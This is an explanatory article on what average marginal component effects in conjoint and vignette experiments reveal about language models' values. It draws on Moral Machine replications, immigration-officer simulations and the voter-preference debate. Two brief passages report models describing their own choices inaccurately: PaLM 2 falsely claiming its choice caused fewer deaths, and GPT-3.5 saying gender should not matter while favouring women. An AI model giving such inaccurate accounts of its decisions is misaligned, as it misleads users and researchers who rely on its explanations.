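# What average attribute effects in vignette experiments reveal about the values of AI models

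## The experiments and the average effect they estimate

A vignette is a short scenario whose features an experimenter varies systematically to learn which ones affect people's judgements. Sociologists and market researchers have used vignettes since the 1970s, and many political scientists began using them after 2014. More recently, researchers have given them to language models, the programs that produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model picks an option in each of thousands of short dilemmas, and the researchers report how much each feature shifts its choices on average. This number is usually called the average marginal component effect, or AMCE.

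Many people who compute the AMCE treat it as a measure of what the model cares about. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, calls AMCEs "indicators of relative importance". A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), combines nine AMCEs into a "preference vector" for each of 75 model configurations. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) reports an experiment in which models recommended hotels, and refers to the models' "revealed weights". It is an open question whether these averages can be read as a model's value weights, meaning how much each attribute counts in a decision rule that adds up considerations. The answer depends on exactly what the experiments estimate, as a very small experiment can show.

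### Two groups in the water

Suppose a rescue boat can reach only one of two groups of drowning people. The experimenter describes each group by two attributes, or features that vary. Age has the levels young and elderly, and size has the levels one person and three people. A profile describes an option by one level of each attribute, so this design has four profiles (young and three, young and one, elderly and three, elderly and one). In each task, a computer draws two profiles at random and asks the respondent which group the boat should save. This is a conjoint experiment, meaning that respondents judge or choose between profiles whose levels are randomly assigned. It is also a forced choice, because the respondent has to pick one of the groups shown. Other designs ask respondents to rate each profile, often on a scale from one to seven.

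Conjoint and vignette experiments differ mainly in layout. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, treat the vignette as a type of conjoint experiment that presents the attributes in a paragraph instead of a table, and the same statistics apply to both. They cite a validation study in which the paragraph version gave effects in the same direction but consistently closer to zero, apparently because people engaged with it less. The two formats are less distinct for a language model, which receives a string of text either way.

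Varying many attributes at once, each independently of the others, lets researchers estimate the effect of each one separately. This solves an old problem of survey experiments. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) gives the example of a study of attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Any effect could have come from any of these, or from the education or religion that readers inferred from them.

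Combining several attributes produces a very large number of possible profiles. Bansak and colleagues described hypothetical candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination by ten attributes, which by their count allowed 233,280 possible profiles. Their 503 respondents saw a total of 15,090 profiles. Most combinations never appeared, so nobody could estimate the appeal of each one. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of one attribute at a time, averaging over the others.

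### A language model as the respondent

When the respondent is a model, the experimenter gives it each task as text, called a prompt, and asks it to choose one of the options. Takemoto's 2023 study took its scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two cases and told the model to answer with "either 'Case 1' or 'Case 2'". Takemoto excluded answers that clearly picked neither case, which made up about 5% of GPT-3.5's answers and about 20% of Llama 2's.

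A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and then draws one. The experimenter can record the drawn answer, as with a person. Estimating a choice probability this way requires repeating the same task, perhaps a hundred times, and taking the share of A's. Where the software exposes the token probabilities, the experimenter can instead compare the probability of "A" with that of "B", which gives a choice probability from a single query.

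How much the repetitions differ depends partly on the temperature setting. A high temperature makes the model's choice of tokens more varied, while at zero the model picks the most probable token practically every time. The repetitions may differ very little. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which tested moral competence in six models, reports that five answers from the same model were largely alike, and its analysis uses only the first.

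The hotel study uses a fuller version of the same procedure. Baig and colleagues gave twelve models lists of five invented hotels, randomising each hotel's guest rating, price, number of reviews, other attributes and position in the list. They collected 3,024 choice sets per model in the main part of the experiment, across three traveller personas and nine prompt wordings, and repeated the exercise at two temperatures.

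In all of these studies the model answers for itself, but other studies use models as stand-ins for people. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, gave models the demographic details of the human participants in six published conjoint studies and compared the models' answers with the participants'. The models sometimes recovered the direction of an effect but estimated its exact size poorly. Such experiments measure how well a model imitates a population and are only indirect evidence about any priorities of its own.

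### The definition

The AMCE comes from Hainmueller and colleagues. In slightly shortened notation, the effect of switching attribute $l$ from level $t_0$ to level $t_1$ is

$$\bar{\pi}_l(t_1,t_0,p)=\sum_{(\mathbf{t},\,\bar{\mathbf{t}})}E\big[\,Y_i(t_1,\mathbf{t},\bar{\mathbf{t}})-Y_i(t_0,\mathbf{t},\bar{\mathbf{t}})\,\big]\;p(\mathbf{t},\bar{\mathbf{t}})$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ stands for the profile's other attributes and $\bar{\mathbf{t}}$ for the competing profile. $Y_i$ equals 1 if respondent $i$ would choose the profile in that situation and 0 if not. $E$ is the average over respondents, and $p(\mathbf{t},\bar{\mathbf{t}})$ is how often each combination of other attributes and competing profile occurs. So the AMCE averages over the profile's other attributes, the competing profile and the respondents.

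For the boat, the AMCE of young against elderly is easy to calculate for a respondent who saves the larger group, saves the younger group if the sizes are equal, and tosses a coin if the two groups are identical. The sum covers eight situations, because the group in question may have one member or three and may face any of four rivals.

A group of three gains nothing from being young if its rival is a single person, since it wins anyway. Against three elderly people, youth turns a coin toss into a certain win, and against three young people it turns a certain loss into a coin toss. Each time it adds 0.5. For a single person, youth adds nothing against either group of three and 0.5 against either single rival. With all eight situations equally likely, the AMCE is

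$$\frac{4\times 0.5+4\times 0}{8}=0.25$$

The frequencies $p$ are the experimenter's to choose, and under a different profile distribution the same respondent can have a different AMCE.

In a survey of people, the AMCE is an average over respondents drawn from a population, and it describes that population. With a single model, the average is instead over repeated responses sampled from the same probabilities, and over anything else the researchers vary, such as personas or the wording of the prompt. Some studies use several models as respondents. Baig and colleagues pool twelve models and report that a top guest rating raises a hotel's chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, but this average need not describe any one of the models.

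### From choices to an estimate

With people, the difference inside the brackets is out of reach. Once someone has answered, no experimenter can wipe their memory and present the identical task with one level changed. Randomisation gets round this. If a computer draws every level independently, then over many tasks the young groups are as large as the elderly groups on average and face the same mix of rivals. Any remaining gap between how often respondents save young groups and how often they save elderly ones must come from age. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, write this as a difference between two observable averages:

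$$\text{AMCE}=E[\,Y\mid \text{young}\,]-E[\,Y\mid \text{elderly}\,]$$

(A model, unlike a person, does permit the direct comparison. The experimenter can send the same prompt twice in separate calls, once with "young" and once with "elderly", and could run the whole boat design, all sixteen ordered pairs, in a few seconds. Realistic designs have far too many combinations for that, which is a good reason to randomise anyway.)

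Suppose the respondent with the simple rule makes these eight choices.

| Task | Group A | Group B | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | young, one | elderly, three | B |
| 2 | young, three | elderly, one | A |
| 3 | elderly, one | young, one | B |
| 4 | elderly, three | young, three | B |
| 5 | young, one | young, three | B |
| 6 | elderly, three | elderly, one | A |
| 7 | elderly, three | young, one | A |
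| 8 | young, three | elderly, three | A |

The table holds sixteen groups, two per task. Eight are young, and the respondent saves five of them (in tasks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8). Eight are elderly, and the respondent saves three (in tasks 1, 6 and 7). The estimated AMCE of young against elderly is

$$\frac{5}{8}-\frac{3}{8}=0.25$$

which happens to hit the true value exactly. In words: switching a group from elderly to young raises its chance of rescue by 25 percentage points on average.

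Most studies get the same quantity from a linear regression. Each of the sixteen groups is a row, the outcome is 1 if the respondent saved the group and 0 if not, and the explanatory variables are indicators for every level except one baseline level per attribute. The coefficients are the estimated AMCEs. Molitor and colleagues stress that under independent randomisation the coefficient equals the AMCE even when attributes interact. The regression therefore doesn't assume that respondents add up points for each attribute.

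On the eight choices above, a regression with indicators for whether a group is young and whether it has three people gives an effect of 0.33 for young, a little more than the 0.25 from the simple difference. By chance, five of the eight elderly groups had three members and only four of the eight young groups did, and the regression adjusts for the advantage this gave the elderly groups. In a large sample, the two figures converge.

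The sixteen rows are not independent observations, though. Saving one group means abandoning the other, so the two outcomes in a task are always opposite, and choices by the same person tend to be similar. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore recommend standard errors clustered by respondent, which allow for any dependence within one person's answers. That correction can't be used in a study of a single model, which has only one respondent and therefore only one cluster. Clustering by task is then the natural choice, and the margin of error covers only chance variation in the scenarios drawn and the answers sampled from that model.

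### Three assumptions, one of them hard

Going from the table to the AMCE requires three assumptions. The respondent's answer to one task must not depend on the other tasks (no carryover). The order of the profiles within a task must not affect which one the respondent picks. Finally, the experimenter must assign the levels at random, and every combination of interest must have some chance of appearing.

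Random assignment of attribute levels is the easiest requirement to meet, with people or with models, because a random number generator can assign them. The analysis needs some care when the design rules out certain combinations. For example, Hainmueller and colleagues did not allow immigrants without a college education to be research scientists. To estimate the effect of one of these linked attributes, the analyst has to compare profiles that share the same level of the other, and then average the differences across the levels where the comparison is possible. A simple difference in means would mix the effects of the two attributes.

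Carryover is a concern with people because they remember the vignettes they have just seen. The standard check compares the effects across rounds. In the same immigration experiment, the penalty for needing an interpreter ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 over five rounds, against 0.16 overall, which suggests little carryover. With a model, the experimenter can rule out carryover by sending each vignette as a new call with no memory of earlier ones, as *Discerning What Matters* did.

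The problem returns when tasks share a conversation. *TPvG* (2026), a study in which models trade money against harm, found different decisions in one-shot and sequential settings. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) presents evidence that placing a record of earlier good or bad deeds before a decision can change what the model does next. Context can matter even in a fresh call. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that putting unrelated text with a negative tone before a dilemma made models less likely to choose the pro-social option in some cases. The estimate is therefore conditional on any fixed preamble in the prompt.

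The order of the options is the difficult factor, because many models have considerable position bias, which is a preference for options in certain places regardless of what they contain. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs of summaries, showing each model every pair in both orders. When the models had to choose, GPT-OSS-120b picked the same slot both times, and so reversed its own verdict, in 24% of pairs, the lowest rate of the four. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest rate, at 53%. Many of the pairs may have been close calls, so these rates might not carry over to life-and-death dilemmas.

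The usual remedy is to randomise or balance the positions. *CCD-Bench* (2025) offered 17 models ten options per dilemma and put each option in each position almost equally often. Position bias was negligible by the study's own measure, but the first position still drew more than its share of choices. Options reflecting the values of Confucian Asia got 15.6% of their selections there, compared with the 10% expected if position had no effect. The average can also hide large differences between models. In Baig and colleagues' study, the first slot in the hotel list was worth about $12 a night across all models, but one model's advantage for the first slot was about ten times the pooled figure.

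Balancing the order spreads violations of the assumption evenly but doesn't remove them, so they still affect the AMCE. Suppose a model chooses whichever group is listed first in a share $q$ of tasks and follows its rule in the rest. In the tasks where it chooses by position, a group wins half the time whatever its age. Those tasks contribute an effect of zero, so the AMCE is multiplied by $1-q$. With $q=0.4$, the 0.25 from the boat example becomes 0.15. A reader who sees only the 0.15 cannot tell whether the model has a weak preference for the young or a firm one combined with a habit of choosing the first option.

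An unbalanced order can do more damage. If the respondent in the table had saved group A whenever the sizes were equal, the elderly groups would have been saved in tasks 3 and 4 and the estimate would have been −0.25, an apparent preference for the elderly caused only by position.

Option labels can also bias a model's choices. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that much of the bias comes from the letters "A" and "B" and less from the positions of the options. For GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice exam, a measure of uneven selection fell from 5.5 to 1.0 when the experimenters removed the letters. This matters most to researchers who read choice probabilities directly from the label tokens, who need to swap the labels as well as the profiles.

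### Reading the number

Some studies report a simpler quantity, the marginal mean, alongside the AMCE or instead of it. The marginal mean of a level is the average rate at which respondents choose profiles with that level. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people on proposals for AI regulation, reports marginal means in the main text and AMCEs in the supplement. In the boat table, the marginal mean is 0.625 for young and 0.375 for elderly. The AMCE is the difference between the two, as the formulas in Hung and colleagues show. A marginal mean needs no baseline level, and in a forced choice between two profiles, a value of 0.5 means indifference.

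Neither number is a count of heads. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) includes a warning that neither is a majority preference, since the AMCE mixes the direction of people's preferences with their strength. (Under uniform randomisation it behaves much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their rank.)

Suppose an election experiment reports an AMCE of 0.04 for female against male candidates. This is the average change in the probability of being chosen when a woman replaces a man against the same randomly drawn opponent. Because that opponent is a woman about half the time, the figure is not the chance that a woman beats a man, or her margin over him, as readers sometimes assume.

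The head-to-head rate is a different number, though in the simplest design one can work it out. Call it $h$. With two equally frequent levels and independently drawn profiles, half of all women face another woman, and exactly one of each such pair wins. The marginal mean for women is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12 h$, the marginal mean for men is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-h)$, and

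$$\text{AMCE}=h-\tfrac12$$

An AMCE of 0.04 means that women win 54% of contests against men. The rule for the boat has an AMCE of 0.25, so it saves the young group in 75% of the tasks that set young against elderly. The maximum AMCE in this design is 0.5, which means that the attribute decides every contest in which it differs.

How the groups are paired matters just as much. Some designs always set a young group against an elderly one, so switching one group's age also switches the other's. The difference in rescue rates is then $h-(1-h)=2h-1$. For the boat it is 0.5, twice the earlier figure, even though the respondent and the rule are the same. Anyone who compares effects across experiments has to check the pairing first. Moral dilemmas for models often use this design. For example, the Moral Machine scenarios on age ask for a choice between younger and older characters.

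Reading AMCEs as weights is problematic even in this small example. In the original boat design, the AMCE is 0.5 for size and 0.25 for age, which makes size look twice as important as age. Hainmueller and colleagues write that conjoint results permit statements about "the relative weight voters place on various criteria". But they also rightly insist that the AMCE is a valid average effect however respondents decide, whether they add up weighted considerations, go through them in strict order of priority, or settle for the first acceptable option.

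The boat respondent compares size first, and no difference in age ever outweighs a difference in size. A respondent who instead added up points for each attribute would make the same choices in this design whether the weight on size was 1% larger than the weight on age or a thousand times larger. The AMCEs would be 0.5 for size and 0.25 for age in both cases.

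## Studies that read the effects as a model's moral preferences

Much of the evidence on the moral preferences of language models comes from a copy of an experiment on people. On the Moral Machine website, launched in 2016, visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes would kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may not represent the populations of their countries.

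### How the Moral Machine built its dilemmas

A computer program built each dilemma from twenty characters, including a boy, an elderly woman, a male doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Each side had one to five characters. Of the thirteen dilemmas in a session, twelve tested six attributes of the characters, with two dilemmas for each attribute, and the last was entirely random. The program also varied three circumstances in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

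This makes nine attributes. The table gives their effects for people, mostly using the rounded figures in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024). For some attributes, the paper's figures vary slightly between passages.

| Attribute | The two sides | Effect for people |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans against the same number of pets | 0.6 |
| Number | a group with extra members against the same group without them | 0.6 |
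| Age | younger against older people | 0.5 |
| Law | legal against illegal crossing | 0.4 |
| Social status | executives against homeless people | 0.3 |
| Fitness | fitter against less fit people | 0.2 |
| Gender | women against their male counterparts | 0.1 |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians against passengers | 0.1 |
| Intervention | staying on course against swerving | 0.06 |

In all the dilemmas behind these figures, the two sides differed on the attribute in question. Males always faced females and the elderly always faced the young, according to the supplement by Awad and colleagues. For the law effect, the researchers used only dilemmas in which one group crossed legally and the other illegally. In this paired design, the AMCE equals $2h-1$, where $h$ is the share of dilemmas in which people spared the side with the given level of the attribute. The exact effect for age is 0.49,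 so people spared the younger group about 75% of the time.

The team later added some dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, but kept them out of the main results. They expected that representing such pairs equally would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender, leave the effect of number unchanged and raise the other three. The effect of age would then drop from 0.5 to 0.25, below that of law. Awad and colleagues present the nine effects as the "relative importance" of nine preferences, but their order depends partly on which pairings the designers allowed.

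The design also prevents the character attributes from competing with one another. In an age dilemma, both sides have the same number of people. In a number dilemma, the larger group is the smaller one plus some extra characters. A visitor might have to choose between one child and three elderly people in the random dilemma, but the age effect comes only from the age dilemmas. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) documents this filter. In the boat example, age and size conflicted in some tasks. Here they don't, so the effects of 0.6 for number and 0.5 for age don't show how many elderly people a visitor would let die to save a child.

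Awad and colleagues recognise that some visitors may have weighed all nine attributes while others followed a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. They still write that groups of countries differ in "the weight they give to some preferences", although they measured only differences in average choice rates. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, dispute that the unequal treatment of people should be called a "preference" at all, and attribute it to the trolley-style format of the questions.

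### From people to language models

Takemoto's 2023 study recreated these dilemmas as text. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 each received 50,000 of them, and GPT-4 received 10,000 because of its cost. The Llama 2 model had seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A version with 13 billion gave almost no valid answers, so Takemoto left it out.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of models' explanations of their own choices, prints a prompt with such a dilemma. In Case 1, the car swerves and kills a large woman, a female executive, a female doctor and a girl. In Case 2, it continues ahead and kills a large man, a male executive, a male doctor and a boy. A model that prefers Case 2 spares the women and the girl and keeps the car on course, so its answer counts towards both the gender effect and the intervention effect.

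Takemoto interpreted larger effects as more pronounced preferences. On this reading, GPT-3.5's three most pronounced preferences were for larger groups, for humans over pets and for women over men. GPT-4's were for humans, larger groups and people who obey the law. Takemoto presents the results as insights into the models' "ethical frameworks".

PaLM 2 is a good test of that interpretation because it had a slight tendency to save the smaller group. Takemoto selected dilemmas in which it had done so and prompted it to explain its choices. It often answered that its choice would lead to fewer deaths, which was false. It gave the same explanation in dilemmas about fitness, where both groups were the same size. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. But if this one is even roughly right about why PaLM 2 chose as it did, the model misidentified which option would kill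 fewer people, and its negative effect is not evidence that it favoured small groups.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the experiment to 52 models, including the four from the first study. Most of the newer ones answered 10,000 dilemmas, and OpenAI's o1, which was expensive to run, answered 5,000. The GPT-4 models had effects above 0.9 for both species and number, against about 0.6 for people. By the formula for paired designs, they saved the humans, or the larger group, in more than 95% of the relevant dilemmas, compared with about 80% for people. bin Ahmad and Takemoto conclude that many models put "excessive emphasis on specific ethical principles". This goes beyond the measurement, since the human figure averages over millions of people who disagree with one another and GPT-4's comes from a single model.

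Some effects changed greatly between versions of the same product. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a law effect of 0.7, so it spared the people crossing legally about 85% of the time. In the versions from June 2023 onwards, the effect was about zero. In dilemmas between pedestrians and passengers, early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash saved the passengers about 85% of the time (an effect of −0.7), and the next version saved the pedestrians about 85% of the time (+0.7).

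bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe such shifts as an evolution in the models' moral judgements. It is possible that new training reversed a moral priority. It is also possible that it changed something more mundane, such as how the model read a long description of who dies in which case. The effects would look the same. At the very least, a number like −0.7 belongs to one version of a model and shouldn't be attributed to "Gemini" in general.

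Other researchers have obtained quite different results with the same kind of dilemma. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) gave 6,500 dilemmas to five models in ten languages and found that the effects for a given model differed between languages. They report that almost all the models, Llama 3 in particular, diverged greatly from human values, for instance by preferring to save fewer people. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's experiment, however, Llama 3 preferred to save more. Oh and Demberg have since run a replication to examine how much such results depend on the prompt.

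### The distance from human preferences

To compare models with people on all nine attributes at once, Takemoto's studies use a single number. If $a_k$ is the model's effect for attribute $k$ and $b_k$ is the human effect, the distance is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(a_k-b_k)^2}$$

A distance of zero means that all nine effects match. In the study of 52 models, the GPT-4 family had distances of 0.6 to 0.8, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models had distances of 0.7 to 0.8. Claude 3 Opus had 1.2, and Google's smallest Gemma 2 model had 2.0. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto treat a short distance as close alignment with human judgements, and write that "larger models generally make better ethical decisions".

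Two imaginary models show how much this interpretation adds. The first tosses a coin in every dilemma, so all its effects are zero. With the human effects in the table, its distance is

$$\sqrt{0.6^2+0.6^2+0.5^2+0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2+0.1^2+0.06^2}\approx 1.1$$

The coin-tosser is therefore slightly closer to human preferences than both Claude 3 Opus and the study's median open-source model, which had a distance of 1.2. A model that always answered "Case 1" would get about the same score as the coin-tosser if the cases were in random order.

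The second imaginary model sides with the human majority in every dilemma about characters, always saving the humans, the larger group, the young, the executives, the fit and the women. Its effects for these six attributes are all 1, and its effects for the three circumstances are zero because the circumstances never influence its choice. Its distance is about 1.6, much worse than the coin-tosser's. Llama 3.1 8B, which tended to save the smaller group, also had a distance of 1.6.

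$D$ works as intended as a measure of how closely a model's choice rates match those of a divided population. These results are odd only if it is supposed to measure moral agreement. People spared the women about 55% of the time, so a model that always spares them is further from the human rate than one that ignores gender and spares them half the time.

Takemoto's paper of January 2026 relates this distance to model size. Its 75 configurations include different sizes and versions of the same model as well as the same model with and without extended reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering). They range from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, though the sizes of the proprietary models are published estimates. Standard models answered 10,000 dilemmas and reasoning models 5,000. The distance fell with size $S$ according to

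$$D\propto S^{-0.10}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.50, so size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human effects. Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger.

Reasoning models were also closer to people, especially the small ones. Takemoto estimates that reasoning shortens the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters and by about 9% for one with 100 billion. A model's release date made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for size.

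The scaling result is solid as a statement about $D$. Takemoto also describes it as the emergence of "more reliable moral judgment", which the coin-tosser again gives reason to doubt. In Takemoto's simplest fit, the distance falls from about 1.4 at one billion parameters to the coin-tosser's 1.1 at roughly eight billion, so a small model in that range could follow the trend just by becoming more random. Takemoto says that nobody has yet tested whether a shorter distance means better moral judgement in practice.

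The results are also becoming outdated. About 95% of the models in the 2026 paper came out in 2024 or 2025, and companies have since replaced many of them. Newer papers don't necessarily use newer models. Hung and colleagues chose older, cheaper ones such as GPT-4o for their conjoint study of September 2026, on the grounds that very advanced models might reason at length instead of quickly reflecting human choices.

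*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) presents a method for bringing a model's choices closer to those of people in a given country. Its main measure of success is a "misalignment score", the distance between the model's effects and the country's human effects on six attributes, averaged over twenty countries. A method could lower this score by making an overly consistent model less consistent, without changing which side the model favours on any attribute.

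A more cautious use of the human data is to compare only rankings. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, asked four models whom a robot should help first, in the languages of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. They compared the answers with the Moral Machine effects for these countries, rescaled so that the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. On saving more people, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0. Japan's score means that its preference for the larger group is the weakest of the 117 countries in the ranking, not that the Japanese are indifferent to numbers. Ng and Kasneci point out that these scores and a model's choice rates are in different units, so their main test is whether a model puts the four countries in the same order as the human data. The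 models largely failed this test.

The human average may also be a poor standard because it can combine different rankings and describe none of them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits Moral Machine choices with several rankings of the characters instead of one. For people, a ranking that protects the vulnerable accounted for 59% of comparisons, and one that protects people of high status accounted for 26%. A model that matched the average exactly could still disagree with most individuals about a particular case.

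### The immigration officers

The same kind of inference appears outside traffic accidents. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being a US immigration officer and gave each model 10,000 choices between two applicants. The applicants differed in nine attributes taken from an earlier survey of Americans by Hainmueller and Hopkins: gender, education, English, country of origin, profession, work experience, job plans, reason for applying and previous trips to the United States. The survey asked people which immigrant they would "personally prefer" to see admitted, a different question from the one the models answered.

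Mao and Zhao analysed the choices with a logit model. This gives every level of every attribute a coefficient, adds up the coefficients for each applicant to get a total $V$, and turns the difference between the totals into a probability:

$$P(\text{admit applicant 1})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_1-V_2)}}$$

Mao and Zhao estimated only main effects, so each level adds the same amount to the total regardless of the rest of the profile. For GPT-4, a contract with an American employer was worth 4.39 more than a plan to look for work after arrival. They report that the contract made admission about 97.5% more probable. That figure matches the gap between two otherwise identical applicants, one with a 98.8% chance and the other with 1.2%. It isn't an AMCE, which would be smaller because applicants in the experiment usually differed in many other ways that also affected the choice.

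Mao and Zhao write that GPT-4 "almost categorically rejects" applicants who once entered the country without authorisation. The coefficient for such an entry is −3.80 compared with never having visited, which is almost decisive between otherwise identical applicants. But a contract outweighs it. Suppose one applicant has an unauthorised entry and a contract, and the other has never visited, has no contract and will look for work. If they are otherwise alike, the first applicant's total is 0.59 higher, and the fitted model predicts that GPT-4 would admit this applicant about 64% of the time.

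Mao and Zhao also conclude that both models follow a strategy to "maximize utility", as people do. They base this partly on the models' preference for skilled applicants with job plans and on interviews in which the models explained their priorities. The logit analysis can't independently support this conclusion, because it assumes that the respondent picks the option with the higher utility.

When Mao and Zhao interviewed GPT-3.5, it said that gender should not influence immigration decisions. In their experiment, however, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured women. Between otherwise identical applicants, the man's chance of admission was about 17 percentage points lower than the woman's for GPT-3.5 and about 25 points lower for GPT-4. The interviews missed this, so the direction of an effect can be informative even when its size is hard to interpret.

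Other interview answers cast doubt on the sums. GPT-3.5 wrote that several earlier visits to the United States might count against someone fleeing persecution, because they could have applied for asylum before. Visits would then have a different effect for a refugee than for someone joining their family, and a single coefficient for visits would average the two effects. Mao and Zhao leave such interactions to future research. Until someone estimates them, the 64% is a prediction from an additive formula that GPT-4's choices may not follow.

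## Direction and intensity of preference

When an AMCE averages over several respondents, its sign can mislead as well as its size. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that an AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is perfectly rational. For example, the AMCE for "young" can be positive when most respondents prefer the old.

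The average marginal component effect (AMCE) combines the direction of a preference with its intensity. Direction is which of two levels a respondent prefers when everything else is equal. Intensity is how far that preference prevails when other attributes favor the other option. A few voters who choose by gender first can therefore outweigh a larger number who have the opposite preference but use gender only to break ties.

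### Five voters and four candidates

Imai's slides on the dispute, *Conjoint Controversy* (2020), reproduce an example by Abramson and colleagues in which five voters rank four candidates. Each candidate is male or female and Republican or Democrat.

| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | male Republican | female Democrat |
| 2 | female Republican | female Republican |
| 3 | male Democrat | male Democrat |
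| 4 | female Democrat | male Republican |

Voters 1 to 3 put party first and want a Republican, but within each party they prefer the man. Voters 4 and 5 put gender first and want a woman, but among candidates of the same gender they prefer the Democrat. If a man runs against a woman from his own party, he therefore wins by three votes to two.

The AMCE is calculated from Borda scores, which give each candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. With four candidates, a voter's favourite gets three points and the last candidate gets none.

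| Candidate | Points from voters 1–3 | Points from voters 4–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| male Republican | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 9 |
| female Republican | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 10 |
| male Democrat | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 5 |
| female Democrat | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 |

The men have 14 points and the women 16. Each point is one vote in a contest between two candidates. Two male candidates each face three rivals before five voters, so the men could have won at most 30 votes, and the same goes for the women. The AMCE of male against female is

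$$\frac{14}{30}-\frac{16}{30}=-\frac{1}{15}$$

On average, then, being male lowers a candidate's chance of getting a vote by about 7 percentage points, although three of the five voters prefer men. (If a candidate can also face an exact copy, with voters tossing a coin, each candidate has four possible rivals and the effect is −1/20.)

The calculation can also go voter by voter. For each of voters 1 to 3, the men collect four of their six possible points and the women two, an effect of 1/3. For voters 4 and 5, the men collect one and the women five, an effect of −2/3. The average is

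$$\frac{3\times\frac13+2\times\left(-\frac23\right)}{5}=-\frac{1}{15}$$

The two voters who put gender first each count twice as much in the average as each of the others. If they still preferred women but put party first, their effects would each be −1/3 and the AMCE would change sign, to +1/15, even though no voter's preference between men and women had changed.

Abramson and colleagues also give a method for bounding the share of respondents who prefer a feature. With only four candidates, these bounds are easy to work out. Suppose each voter prefers the same gender in both parties. A voter who prefers men then has an effect of 1/3 or 2/3, and a voter who prefers women has an effect of −1/3 or −2/3. For an AMCE of $a$, the share who prefer men must lie between $a+\tfrac13$ and $a+\tfrac23$. In the example, the bounds are 27% and 60%, and the true share is 60%, the highest the AMCE allows.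 Any AMCE between −1/6 and 1/6 is compatible with either a majority who prefer men or a majority who prefer women.

Adding attributes widens the bounds. With a third two-level attribute there are eight candidates, and a voter's gender effect can be as small as 1/7 or as large as 4/7. An AMCE of zero is then possible whether 20% or 80% of voters prefer men. Real designs often have more attributes, so a small AMCE is very weak evidence of how many respondents are on each side.

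### The vote-share reply

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, the last three of whom introduced the AMCE, accept this arithmetic. They extend the link with Borda scores to designs where some profiles are more common than others, provided the two profiles in a task are drawn independently. The AMCE is then proportional to a difference in expected Borda scores, which count how often a candidate would beat randomly drawn rivals.

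They disagree that this is a defect. In an election, the AMCE is the average effect of an attribute on a candidate's share of the vote, regardless of how voters decide. In the example, a randomly chosen man gets 47% of the vote against a random rival, and a randomly chosen woman gets 53%. A party that wants votes should nominate a woman, even though most voters would prefer a man to a woman from the same party.

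Their best example is handedness. Suppose right-handed voters prefer right-handed candidates if everything else is equal. Most voters are right-handed, so a large majority prefers them. But real candidates also differ in party, policy and experience, and hardly anyone would vote on handedness. The AMCE of handedness would therefore be close to zero, which is correct if the question is what decides elections. Counting how many voters prefer right-handed candidates would make handedness look very important.

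The dispute is partly about which question to ask, and the five voters give a different answer to each.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party? | 3 of 5 |
| In how many of the four contests between a man and a woman does the man win a majority? | 3 of 4 |
| What share of the votes in those contests do the men get? | 9 of 20 |
| What is the AMCE of male against female? | −1/15 |

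The men win three contests by three votes to two, but the male Democrat loses to the female Republican by five to zero. Across the four contests, the men therefore receive fewer votes than the women, nine to eleven.

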